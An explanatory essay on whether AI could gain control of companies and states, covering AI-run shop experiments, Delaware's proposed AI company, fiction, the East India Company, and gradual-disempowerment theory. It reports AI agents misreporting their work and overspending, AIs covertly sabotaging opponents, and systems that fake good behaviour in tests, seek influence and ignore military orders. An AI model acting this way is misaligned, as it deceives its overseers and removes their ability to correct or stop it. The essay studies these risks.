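# Whether AI could come to control companies and states, and what legal rights would follow

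## What it means for AI to control a company or a state

An AI system controls an organisation when the organisation does what the system decides, regardless of who owns its shares or holds office. Company lawyers, legislators and AI-safety researchers now treat this as a practical possibility. Software can already do much of the daily work of running a small business, and the law lets organisations own property, make contracts and go to court. Software that directs an organisation can use those powers without holding them itself. In the most extreme case, a company's software signs contracts, pays suppliers and hires people without any human reading its decisions.

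A gift shop in San Francisco called Andon Market comes fairly close to being a company controlled by an AI. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems run businesses, took a three-year lease on the premises and, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, left the rest to a program named Luna. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that Luna was given a budget of $100,000, a credit card, internet access and an instruction to open a profitable store. Luna posted job listings within five minutes, interviewed applicants by phone, hired two people and found contractors to paint the walls. It chooses the stock and sets the prices, and Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) presents it as effectively the shop's chief executive. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, mentions vendors who stopped replying and consignment deals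 with local artists, all within the first 13 days.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, claims that businesses like this one run without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He is describing his own product, and some facts don't fit his claim well. Humans helped sign the lease and get the permits, which Luna struggled with. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay. Petersson has also said the company will step in if it has to. Whether Luna "controls" the shop therefore depends on which decisions one considers and what the word means.

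### The legal vocabulary

Luna is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as sending messages, making payments or running code. A program that changes the price of a candle in the till, orders more stock and emails the supplier is an agent, whereas a chatbot that suggests a price is only giving advice. Legal drafters sometimes define the term more narrowly. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill that legislators have yet to debate, defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". The wider sense is more useful because the amount of supervision is in dispute, and a definition shouldn't settle it in advance.

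A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Every human being has this status, called legal personhood, and so does a company. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) traces modern corporate personhood to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company became able to own property, make contracts and sue as a single entity. The rights of legal persons include owning property, suing and opening a bank account, and their duties include paying taxes, keeping contracts and answering for negligent harm. Lawmakers can grant some of these rights and duties without the others. Brakel, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, a group that opposes personhood for AI, calls a company's personhood "thin" and a human citizen's, which includes the vote, "thick". He also excludes free speech from thin personhood, although the US Supreme Court has protected companies' political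 speech.

Companies usually have limited liability, which means their owners do not have to pay the company's debts themselves. If an owner puts $100,000 into a shop that ends up owing $300,000, the creditors can take the shop's money and property, but normally not the owner's house. A limited liability company (LLC) is a US business form that combines this protection with unusual freedom to set internal rules. A contract called the operating agreement sets out how the LLC is run and who makes which decisions. For example, two sisters who own a bakery can agree that the elder decides about bread and the younger about money. Lawyers have asked whether such an agreement could give every decision to software, and whether the LLC could then continue with no owners at all.

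In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), the rules and votes run as programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Members vote on proposals with digital tokens, as CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* explains. If they vote to pay a web designer, the program can release the money without a treasurer's signature. The word "autonomous" is slightly misleading, since a DAO may contain no AI and humans may cast every vote. An AI-controlled entity is a company or other legal person, of any legal form, in which software makes the decisions. Legal writers also call it an "algorithmic entity".

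### Control on paper and control in practice

Formal control is the authority to make decisions under the law or an organisation's rules. Effective control is the power to decide in practice, whoever has that authority. Different people often hold the two even when no AI is involved, as when a board of directors approves whatever the founder proposes.

Signatures are part of formal control. According to The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, a contract binds a company under Delaware agency law only if the signatory had authority. Actual authority comes from the company's governing documents. Apparent authority arises when the company leads the other party to believe that the signatory may sign. A supplier who takes an order from software relies on one or the other. That authority determines whether the company must pay for the order, but not whether any human there wanted it or knew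 about it.

The following scale sorts cases by effective control. It is home-made, with no standing in law or computer science.

1. AI advises and a human decides. A shopkeeper asks a chatbot what to charge and then sets the price herself.
2. AI decides and a human reviews. Software places the orders, and a manager reads them and cancels the bad ones.
3. AI decides and a human only signs, or could overrule only in principle. The manager now receives 400 orders a day and approves them all with one click.
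4. No human can overrule. The orders go out whatever the owner, a court or the police try to do about it.

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, which is roughly at level 2. The journalist, Evan Ratliff, shared the role of chief executive with an AI agent and put other agents in charge of technology, sales and personnel. The agents handled daily operations, and he had to check their work. He estimated that they made up a tenth of what they told him, including a report that mobile performance was up 40% when no development work had taken place. His checks sometimes came late. After he joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours planning one and used up $30 in computing credits before he shut them down.

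Levels 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart because the organisation chart can look identical at both. The difference depends on whether the reviewer knows enough to refuse and is realistically able to. Counting refusals helps a little, but a low count may mean either that the reviewer approves everything without checking or that the software is seldom wrong. Different parts of a company can also be at different levels. By Petersson's account, stock and prices at Andon Market look close to level 3, while humans stayed involved in the lease. Since Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff and says that it will intervene, its power to overrule the AI seems real. Level 2 with light review is probably the fairest label for the shop as a whole.

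Level 4 requires far more than having no human director. A company without one still keeps its money in a bank, rents its computers from somebody and is subject to courts that can dissolve it. Delaware's proposed "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), for example, would need no directors, executives or employees (Fasken, *AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026). But the Delaware General Assembly draft would require an applicant to swear that it can terminate its AI agent. Officials could also suspend the company or ask a court to dissolve it, according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, two of the plan's backers. These provisions rule out level 4 on paper, but whether an applicant could actually terminate a very capable system is a technical question that a sworn statement cannot settle.

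The same scale applies to governments. Suppose a minister signs benefit decisions that software has drafted and nobody has read. The minister still has formal control because a statute names the minister, but the ministry is at level 3. Unlike a company, a government has no state above it to correct it, so correction comes from inside, from voters, judges, legislators, soldiers and officials. If they too come to act on whatever software decides, a country could approach level 4 even though all its offices still exist.

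### Three claims that need separate evidence

In its most modest sense, "AI takes control" can mean that AI controls one organisation. This is also the easiest claim to test, because someone only has to find the organisation, look at who makes its decisions and see what happens when a human objects. A company could meet the description at level 3 and do little harm beyond losing its creditors' money.

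AI control can also mean that AI-controlled organisations come to hold so large a share of wealth or state power that humans cannot reverse it. In a passage that Brakel quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns of companies without humans that outcompete all others, lobby politicians and sue people in court. Petersson described a commercial version to Lichtenberg, saying that the danger to established firms comes from new ones with basically no humans in them. Getting from one AI-run shop to the world Harari describes would require AI-run companies to beat human-run ones across much of the economy, any human owners of the AI-run companies to lose the ability or the wish to take decisions back, and legislatures and courts to fail to act in time.

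All of this could happen without a single company being at level 4. Each owner might be able to overrule the software but never do it, because they would lose money to rivals. Humans would then be collectively unable to change course, even though each owner still had a veto. AI-safety researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, with no single seizure of power.

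A third possibility is that a few people use AI to dominate everyone else. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power using AI in place of human supporters. The AI need not control anything itself, and may operate at level 1 or 2, following the group's orders. This matters for remedies because making AI systems reliably obey their owners reduces the danger that the systems themselves take control, but it would also help a would-be dictator. An argument that AI will stay obedient therefore doesn't show that a coup is unlikely. Evidence that Luna can run a shop, in turn, does little to show that anyone could use AI to carry out a coup.

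### Control without rights, and rights without control

Luna makes many of the decisions in a shop but is not a legal person, so it cannot own the candles it orders. The legal person is the company behind it, which holds the lease and employs the staff. An entity can also be a legal person without being able to make such decisions. Several rivers, as Brakel notes, have a form of legal personhood, but humans have to act in their name. A newborn baby is a full legal person but could not run a business.

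Proposals for AI-run companies blur the distinction between having control and having rights, because the AI would control a company that has rights. An AIC could own property, take on obligations and sue in its own name, all at the direction of its AI agent, but the rights would belong to the company. The Delaware General Assembly draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only in its role as the company's manager. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and their foreseeable consequences, presumably so that courts can apply liability rules that depend on intent. This falls well short of giving the agent property or a vote. Press coverage can miss the difference. The summary of Culshaw (2026), in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*, says an Argentine bill would grant legal personality to AI, but the bill would create a type of company with a compulsory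 human administrator, as CNA found.

Control and rights affect each other. An AI system that owns nothing has to work through somebody else's bank account, which that person can close. If software could hold property, or direct a company that no human owned, people would lose one of the simplest ways of taking back control. Ownership could therefore make a badly run shop harder to shut, though it would not make the software better at running one.

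Some objections to AI personhood have little to do with control. Brakel fears that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks that the firm would not take in its own name, and leave it to fail when things go wrong. This objection is about who pays for the losses, and it would apply equally to an entity in which humans made every decision. Critics have long made the same complaint about subsidiaries. The Delaware plan partly addresses it. As Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the plan, the owner would lose limited liability after failing to give the company enough capital or after using it for fraud or a willful violation of law.

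### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments such as Andon Market are the best evidence on competence, but they go out of date quickly. Luna once muddled the staff schedule and, when hiring a painter, picked Afghanistan from a drop-down menu, according to The Indian Express. Those errors came from one model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) in one shop, so they don't establish a limit on what later systems can do. Reported successes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the company reporting them often sells the technology and has people ready to help. These experiments provide evidence about control of a single organisation, but hardly any about the wider claims.

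When a company or government gives an AI system a seat or a title, it shows what people are willing to do outside a test. But until somebody establishes who wrote the decisions, the appointment is evidence of formal control at most, and often only of a wish for publicity.

Legal analysis can establish what present law permits or forbids. Where no court has ruled, it can only predict how judges would decide, and even a clear permission does not show that anyone will use it or that the software is capable enough. Legislation is stronger evidence once it passes, though a draft mainly shows what its sponsors want. Surveys measure what the public or the legal profession would accept, which matters for future law, but they are poor evidence about what AI systems will be able to do.

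People can't wait to see humans lose control irreversibly before judging whether it could happen, so they have to rely more on theory and history. Theory can describe the steps by which control might pass to AI and identify which ones the argument depends on, but it can't establish their probability on its own. The history of companies includes non-human legal persons that gained great power, and states that later restrained them. But all of those companies had human staff, who could refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. Fiction is useful mostly as a record of people's expectations of AI, which influence what they notice and overlook.

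## Comparison with rogue robots in fiction and with companies in history

Much of what people expect of AI comes from the rogue-robot story, in which machines with bodies turn on humans and take power by force. The Czech writer Karel Čapek set the pattern in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which also gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a factory assembles robots from artificial flesh and sells them so cheaply that the world's industry comes to depend on them. The robots eventually rebel, besiege the factory and kill every human except one, a builder whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

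In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war, and its machines then hunt the survivors. Skynet also sends a killer with a metal skeleton and human skin back in time to murder the mother of the future leader of the human resistance. As in Čapek's play, the machines have bodies, they intend to harm humans, their violence is open, and the old order ends suddenly.

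In both plots, humans first hand over the power that the machines later use against them. During the ten years between the early scenes of *R.U.R.* and the revolt, the world economy comes to depend on robots, human births decline, and governments arm robots and use them as soldiers. Skynet can start its war only because people have already put it in charge of their defences. *R.U.R.* also includes an argument about rights. A visitor from the League of Humanity wants to free the robots and asks that they at least be paid, but the managers answer that robots don't like anything, so wages would be no use to them.

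### Fiction in which machines rule through institutions

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions, while an elected World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, holds the highest office. Byerley notices small errors in the Machines' work and suspects that a movement opposed to them is disobeying their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to do slight damage to their opponents' careers and businesses. They do this so that they can go on guiding humanity for what they calculate is its own good, and they keep it secret to avoid resistance. Disobeying them doesn't help, because they treat each ignored instruction as data and adjust the next one. There is no revolt and Byerley keeps his formal control, but the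 world has come close to level 4 of the control scale, where no human can overrule the AI.

In *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), a novel about a near future of runaway computing, a lawyer telephones the hero, Manfred Macx, to ask whether he is a director of a certain company. Macx finds that he is only a contractor. The company's president, secretary and chair are three other companies, which own all its shares in equal parts and have rules written in Python, a programming language. The lawyer wants a human to sue but finds only companies run by software. Macx set up these companies, and their legal structure shields him. At this point in the novel, the robot companies serve a human who does not want to be found.

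In the two remaining stories, the takeover uses both institutions and other means. In Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), a dying game designer leaves behind a program that activates when his obituary appears. It kills people and infiltrates companies, many of which give in for fear of destruction. Humans carry out much of its work. The physicist Max Tegmark's non-fiction book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about a secret team whose AI, Prometheus, earns its first money from online piecework. It then produces films, later inventions sold through companies with human front men, and then news and political influence. Eventually a single power runs the planet. The team keeps Prometheus confined and gives the orders throughout, so the story is closer to an AI-enabled coup than to a takeover by the AI itself.

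The table sets the two pictures side by side.

| | Robots that revolt | Machines that rule through institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Means of power | Weapons and bodies | Money, contracts, official posts, control of information |
| Speed | A sudden break, over hours or days | Years of small decisions to delegate |
| Visible signs | Violence that nobody can miss | Few; the same people sign, but they no longer read or refuse |
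| Who cooperates | Almost nobody once the revolt begins | Staff, suppliers, investors and officials, mostly for pay or convenience |
| Defence that fits | Force and an off switch | Company law, ownership registers, and humans able and willing to veto |

Neither set of defences is much use against the other danger. An army can't do much about a company that pays its taxes and keeps its contracts, and an ownership register won't stop a drone. A register can reveal a ring like Macx's early enough for a court to order someone to break it up. The human veto is the weakest of the institutional defences, because reviewers can stop using it without any change in the rules. When software takes over one office after another, a government also has no obvious day on which to start responding, as it would in a revolt.

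### Harari's case against the Hollywood picture

The historian Harari, who warns of companies without humans, thinks robot films do harm by reassuring people. In an autumn 2024 interview, which Gardels reported in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, he credited Hollywood with drawing attention to AI long before most people thought about it. But he argued that viewers who grew up with *The Terminator* see no robot rebellion coming and conclude that all is well. He objected that the films show an AI that has to build its power from nothing, by mining metal and assembling an army, whereas real systems start inside human institutions and can take them over "from within".

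Harari compares such a system to a top American tax lawyer, who is weaker than any lion when alone on the savannah but more powerful than all the world's lions together within the American legal system, because he or she knows how to use its rules. He expects many "AI bureaucrats" in hospitals, schools and armies to hold this kind of power. None of them would need to hate anyone to do harm. Gardels likens them to Adolf Eichmann as the philosopher Hannah Arendt described him, an official who did enormous harm without reflecting on what he was doing.

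Part of this argument is out of date. Harari called the AI systems of 2024 "idiots" outside their narrow fields and gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and cannot bake a cookie. Luna's work at Andon Market, from hiring to pricing, is already fairly wide for one program. But his conclusion about institutions doesn't depend on AI being narrow. A more general system can use more of a company's powers, so that conclusion probably gets stronger as the software improves. His assurance that the robot rebellion is "nowhere in sight" gets weaker, since he based it partly on AI being able to do only one thing at a time.

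Harari also doubts that anyone could switch AI off. He grants that engineers could stop one malfunctioning system, even one trying to launch missiles. But if people found after some years that AI throughout the health service, the schools and the army had been a mistake, they could not shut it all down at once, any more than they could have switched off the Industrial Revolution. This is a point about dependence, and it would apply to electricity too. It shows that a sudden general shutdown would be ruinous, but it doesn't rule out a slow withdrawal, one ministry or company at a time, if enough people still knew how to do the work and had the authority to take it back.

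### Whether institutions are enough without force

An AI that controls a company needs no weapons for ordinary business, because the company can rely on the state's power of coercion. If the company owns flats and a tenant stops paying, it can sue, as any landlord can. A judge orders an eviction and officers carry it out, and neither the judge nor the officers need to know that software decided to sue.

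The officers who use force on behalf of an AI-run company can also use it against the company. If a parliament votes to dissolve the company, they can seize its servers and freeze its bank account. Control through institutions alone therefore lasts only while the people with weapons and physical access keep cooperating. An AI might keep them cooperating for a long time by paying them, misinforming them or making itself too useful to remove. In Harari's version, people may still pull the trigger while AI gives the orders, and soldiers normally obey orders that arrive through the usual channels.

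Human obedience is least certain when orders are extreme. Soldiers have refused to fire on crowds, and officials have leaked plans or stayed at home. States have always ultimately depended on coercion, but coercion has so far required many obedient people, which has limited what any ruler could demand. Robots would matter for this reason even if none ever rebelled. A police force of machines would carry out an eviction or a massacre for whoever could issue a valid command, whether a minister, an AI system directing the ministry, or the plotters in an AI-enabled coup.

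The two scenarios could therefore combine. Software could first gain effective control of a ministry or a large company through ordinary delegation, and the institution could then buy machines to replace its guards, police or soldiers. A human veto would then be much weaker, because nobody would be left to enforce it. The governments in *R.U.R.* take a similar step when they arm the robots years before the revolt.

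Replacing soldiers with machines would not by itself free a ruler from needing human cooperation, because the people who supply the machines' electricity, spare parts and ammunition could still strike. But even a partly automated army reduces the number of people a ruler has to persuade. Company law and ownership registers are the right defences early on, but they work only while somebody is willing and able to enforce a court's order. This is a reason to keep humans in posts where refusing an order would make a difference, even if machines could do the work more cheaply.

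### Companies that governed territory

History offers better evidence than fiction on whether a legal person can rule. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, had a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia and a charter that let it build forts, make treaties and wage war. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* describes it as having many characteristics of an imperial state. The company's forces slaughtered the population of the Banda Islands, which had resisted its demand for exclusive trade. The article points out that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has invoked the company's founding in support of "non-human corporations" without mentioning this violence.

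Its English rival, the East India Company, went further. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 as a body of merchants, and for more than a century it mainly traded. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The emperor remained formally sovereign and a local prince, the nawab, kept his title, but the company had effective control because it had the money and the stronger army. By the early nineteenth century it had well over 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

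The British Parliament ended the East India Company's rule 85 years after first imposing serious controls on it. By the early 1770s the company was short of cash and needed a government loan, which gave ministers leverage. The Regulating Act of 1773 set up a governor-general with a council and a supreme court in Calcutta, and it required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and government. A much tougher bill failed in the House of Lords in 1783, after the company campaigned against it and the king intervened. The milder India Act of 1784 left the directors in place under a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the company's civil, military and revenue business. In 1857 a large part of the company's Bengal army mutinied. British forces put down the rebellion, and the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territories and powers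 to the Crown.

The history of the East India Company supports some of the worry about AI-controlled companies. A legal person created for trade came to collect taxes, run courts and command an army, and it lobbied against its own regulation with some success. The history also shows what a state needs to take power back. Parliament could amend the company's charter or refuse to renew it, the directors lived within reach of English courts, and the Crown had its own forces. The people of Bengal had none of these advantages, and they did not vote the company out. A weak state facing a rich AI-controlled company might be closer to Bengal's position than to Britain's.

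Harari accepts the precedent only in part. The Irish Times quotes his warning that a country granting AI legal personhood risks becoming "not a company state, but an AI state", which he says has no historical parallel. The newspaper's columnist replies that corporations already operate as non-human intelligences, because their founders set them up to pursue profit regardless of the harm to human life.

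### Corporations as "slow AI"

Stross gave an earlier version of the columnist's reply in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their origin to some time between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, a British act let people form a company by registering it, where they had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. According to Boing Boing (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang holds the same view of corporations as Stross.

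Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up all the metal in the solar system doing so. A carmaker's overt goal is to make cars, but it also needs revenue to avoid going bankrupt or being bought by a larger firm. It usually earns that revenue by making cars. Sometimes it instead changes its surroundings so that money comes in anyway, for example by lobbying for roads and for laws that favour drivers over trams and pedestrians. In his account, individual people matter little to the process because the firm can replace any employee with another person or with software, and can even dismiss its chief executive.

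An old piece of company law fits this description well. Watson, a law professor, writes in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* that in 1657 the English East India Company's board became bound to serve the company's permanent capital fund instead of following the shareholders' instructions. From then on, the directors had a goal that no particular human had to share. Watson concludes that replacing such a board with AI would be "an incremental change", because the directors are already so constrained that the company runs almost automatically. She expects the replacement neither to increase nor to reduce the potential for harm.

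The analogy shows that an artificial person can pursue a goal for generations, outlast everyone who works for it and alter the law in its own favour. It is less convincing as a picture of relentless power. By Stross's own figures, the typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts fewer than 20 now. He attributes this mostly to takeovers. Such competition may make companies ruthless, but it also keeps most of them from holding power for long. The English company probably owed its power more to its army and to the monopoly it held for much of its life than to being a corporation.

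Some writers use the comparison with companies to dismiss fears about AI. Boing Boing presents technology billionaires as people who project their fear of their own businesses onto computers. Even if that were true of all of them, it would not be evidence of what computers can do. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to an essay by Chiang, offers a better explanation of the likeness. Evolution, markets and elections each push hard towards a single result, such as offspring, money or votes, and a superintelligent AI might do the same. Companies and AI would then be alike because both optimise in a way that human minds do not, and the danger from companies would be no reason to doubt the danger from AI.

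The biggest difference, which the word "slow" obscures, is that people made every decision in the chartered companies. Brakel notes that the Dutch company could act only at the speed of its human officers, while an AI system can run as thousands of copies. He adds that an identifiable human director stands behind every corporate decision, but this seems to overstate how easily corporate decisions can be traced to a person. Watson writes that companies separate ownership from control, and control from both implementation and accountability, so it can be very hard to say who was responsible. Parliament did try Warren Hastings, the first governor-general of Bengal, for his conduct in India, but the trial lasted seven years and ended in his acquittal.

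Human staff did not reliably protect the governed, either. Employees of the Dutch East India Company did the killing on the Banda Islands, and enough of them obeyed orders for it to happen. If that is typical, Watson may be right that removing people from the boardroom would change less than people hope or fear. But her comparison concerns directors, and an AI-controlled company might also do without the clerks, managers and guards below them. Soldiers in the British East India Company's army mutinied in 1857, whereas software that follows instructions perfectly would not disobey the people in charge.

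The companies were also easier to take over because people staffed them. When the Crown replaced the East India Company, it inherited officials and soldiers who could understand the change and had reasons to accept it, including pay, pensions and the fear of punishment. Most kept working under the new government. A state that took over an AI-controlled company would need the software to accept new instructions or be able to run the business without it. The history of the chartered companies doesn't show whether a state could do either.

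## Theories of how control could pass to AI

Most theories of how AI could gain control begin with managers, investors and officials voluntarily handing over decisions because software makes them faster or more cheaply. Some writers think competition would then stop people from taking the decisions back. Others think that once people's work was no longer needed, economies and governments would stop providing for them. A separate group of writers worries that a few people could use obedient AI to seize a state and rule it themselves.

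### Competition between automated companies

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, doubts that an AI catastrophe would start with a malicious system surprising its makers. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that a program that learns by trial and error improves fastest at goals people can measure quickly, because it needs a score to learn from. Such a program can learn to persuade a voter to support a candidate by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Helping the voter work out whether the candidate would bring about the society the voter wants is much harder, because no quick score exists for it.

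Institutions already use measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two. A police force could drive down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company could raise its profits by manipulating customers. People would notice some of this and fix the measures. But once the systems became too complicated for humans to follow, people would need software to fix the measures, and that software would itself be built to maximize a score of its own. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

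Christiano then adds a stronger assumption, that training will sometimes produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. He doesn't know how often this would happen, but he thinks it very plausible. Such a system would score well in tests because that would get it more work and authority. Testers who reward systems for seeming well behaved would therefore also reward systems that only pretend to be. The systems would remain useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack caused a breakdown from which people could not recover. There might also be no visible breakdown, and military leaders might issue an order one day and find that the automated army ignores it.

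Influential AI systems might not want a breakdown, since they would have the most to lose from one, and they might police each other to prevent it. But a system could gain from a breakdown if it expected people to take away its influence otherwise. It would not need a joint plan with other systems, just as China's regional commanders broke the country up after 1916 without agreeing to do so.

Andrew Critch, also an AI-safety researcher, tells a more detailed story about companies, which he calls the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Its steps are roughly as follows:

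1. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff.
2. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
3. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the others and trade more and more with each other. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until the group can run without any outside supplier.
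4. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. Governments can't follow what the companies are doing. They also struggle to take them to court, because competition law looks mainly for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals are not theirs, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

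The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier called a closed network of this kind an "ascended economy". Critch adds versions of the story with different details. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow them or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, because the pressure to produce more cheaply remains no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the rest keep going if one person wanders off, and the straggler catches up. Shutting down or correcting a single company would therefore achieve little.

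Firms do copy rivals that undercut them, although a local monopoly or a regulated utility can resist for a long time. The third step is less believable, because a closed network would need its own mines, power stations and chip factories, along with robots that can build and repair all of them. Critch assumes that such robots exist. The AI systems that have run shops so far still needed people to sign leases and paint walls. Without the third step, people who work for the suppliers could still stop the companies by refusing to deliver.

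### Whether obedient AI would prevent it

An AI system is aligned with its owners if it reliably does what they want. If every company's software were aligned with its shareholders, it is hard to see why that software would poison the water they drink. An aligned chief executive would tell the board what was likely to happen and ask for instructions. It might also help the board negotiate with other companies. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost a very rich economy little, so companies that did this would be at only a small disadvantage.

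Even if software obeys every instruction, a company's board may give up control by telling it to stop asking for approval. Suppose the software consults the board every Monday, while a competitor's software closes deals within the hour without consulting anyone. The board may cut the meetings to one a month and then drop them, even though it wishes every board would slow down. The boards would have lost control because they failed to agree to slow down together, and competition law can make such an agreement harder by forbidding rivals to agree on how they do business.

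Humans have solved some problems in which a company would lose business by acting alone. Governments make all carmakers fit seat belts, for example, so no carmaker loses sales by fitting them. A rule requiring human review of large decisions in every company would work the same way, at least within one country. The rule would be harder to keep if review slowed companies enough to reduce their profits substantially. Most companies would probably comply if it cost them 1% of profits, but if it cost half, they would look for ways around the law or move abroad.

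Owners may not have AI that obeys them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models many small, identical companies with human owners. Each company has a fixed amount of AI capacity, which its AI agent divides between useful services and an unauthorised task. The task raises a score that the agent pursues, but the score benefits the owner only through any effect on profits. Each further gain in the score takes more capacity than the last, which limits how much the agent diverts.

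The owner in this model knows the agent's goals and predicts how it will respond, so diversion doesn't depend on deception. The owner may tolerate some diversion, as an employer may tolerate staff using the office printer for personal documents. In an extension, owners can pay to check on their agents, and the cost of checking affects how much control they have. The model makes Christiano's worry about scores more precise, but someone would still have to measure how much real agents would divert.

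### Human shareholders and compound growth

Companies in the production web would still have shareholders, who can vote to take out the profits, replace the management or close the business. Whether they would use these powers in time depends partly on how fast AI-run companies grow. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast.

Suppose AI-run companies start with 0.1% of all capital, meaning the machines, buildings, software and other assets used in production. Everyone else's capital is then 999 times as large. If AI-run companies grow 20% a year and the rest of the economy grows 3%, the ratio between the two shifts by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165, each year. The AI-run companies pass half of all capital when the accumulated shift reaches 999:

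years = ln(999) / ln(1.20/1.03) ≈ 45

At 50% a year, the same formula gives about 18 years. The table adds a slower case and holds growth in the rest of the economy at 3%.

| Yearly growth of AI-run companies | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years | Passes half after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Never |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.37% | 105 years |
| 20% | 0.46% | 2.1% | 45 years |
| 50% | 4.1% | 65% | 18 years |

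The calculation assumes that the gap in growth persists, that the companies reinvest all their profits, and that no tax or human owner intervenes. None of these assumptions is safe. Young companies often grow very fast and then slow down as they run out of customers or as rivals copy them. Owners could also stop the process without any new law. If they took out enough profit each year to cut growth from 20% to 3%, the companies would grow no faster than everyone else, and their share would stay at 0.1%.

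But the share can grow even if some owners spend their profits, because those who reinvest will own most of the capital after a few decades. In the 20% case, AI-run companies still hold less than 9% of capital after 30 years, which might not alarm anybody, but they pass half only 15 years later.

These companies could hold a majority of capital and still be under human control, because an owner such as a pension fund could replace the software at any time. Christiano answers that investors might "own" their shares and still lose their influence, because they would depend on AI advisers to tell them how their money was being used. The advisers could make them believe that they were changing the world when they were not. These investors would be at level 3 on the control scale, where a human formally approves decisions but doesn't really make them.

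Investors might also hand control to AI because it earns them more money. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) describes a "capital singularity", in which investors find that they get the best returns by pooling their money and leaving the decisions to a few human or AI agents. It has so far been unclear whether large pools of capital outperform small ones. The paper predicts that they will once AI lets everyone analyse all public information, because the money to act on that information will then be scarce.

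People who rely on ownership to keep their power may still lose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, although they began with most of the advantages. The aristocrats owned land while the growth was in factories and trade, so the comparison fits a family whose only asset is its house better than someone with shares in AI-run companies, who would own part of what was growing. The comparison is also limited because the aristocrats lost out to other humans, who had good reason to want political power for themselves.

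### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors argue that control could pass to AI without AI systems seeking power or even disobeying, and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. Their argument has six claims.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems need human work and thought to function.
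3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect each other, so a loss of human influence in one spreads to the rest.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and the loss may be permanent.

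Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people. The researchers note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70% of spending. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and the customer can pay because he or she earns a wage too. If software and robots did the work, most households would no longer earn wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those households want.

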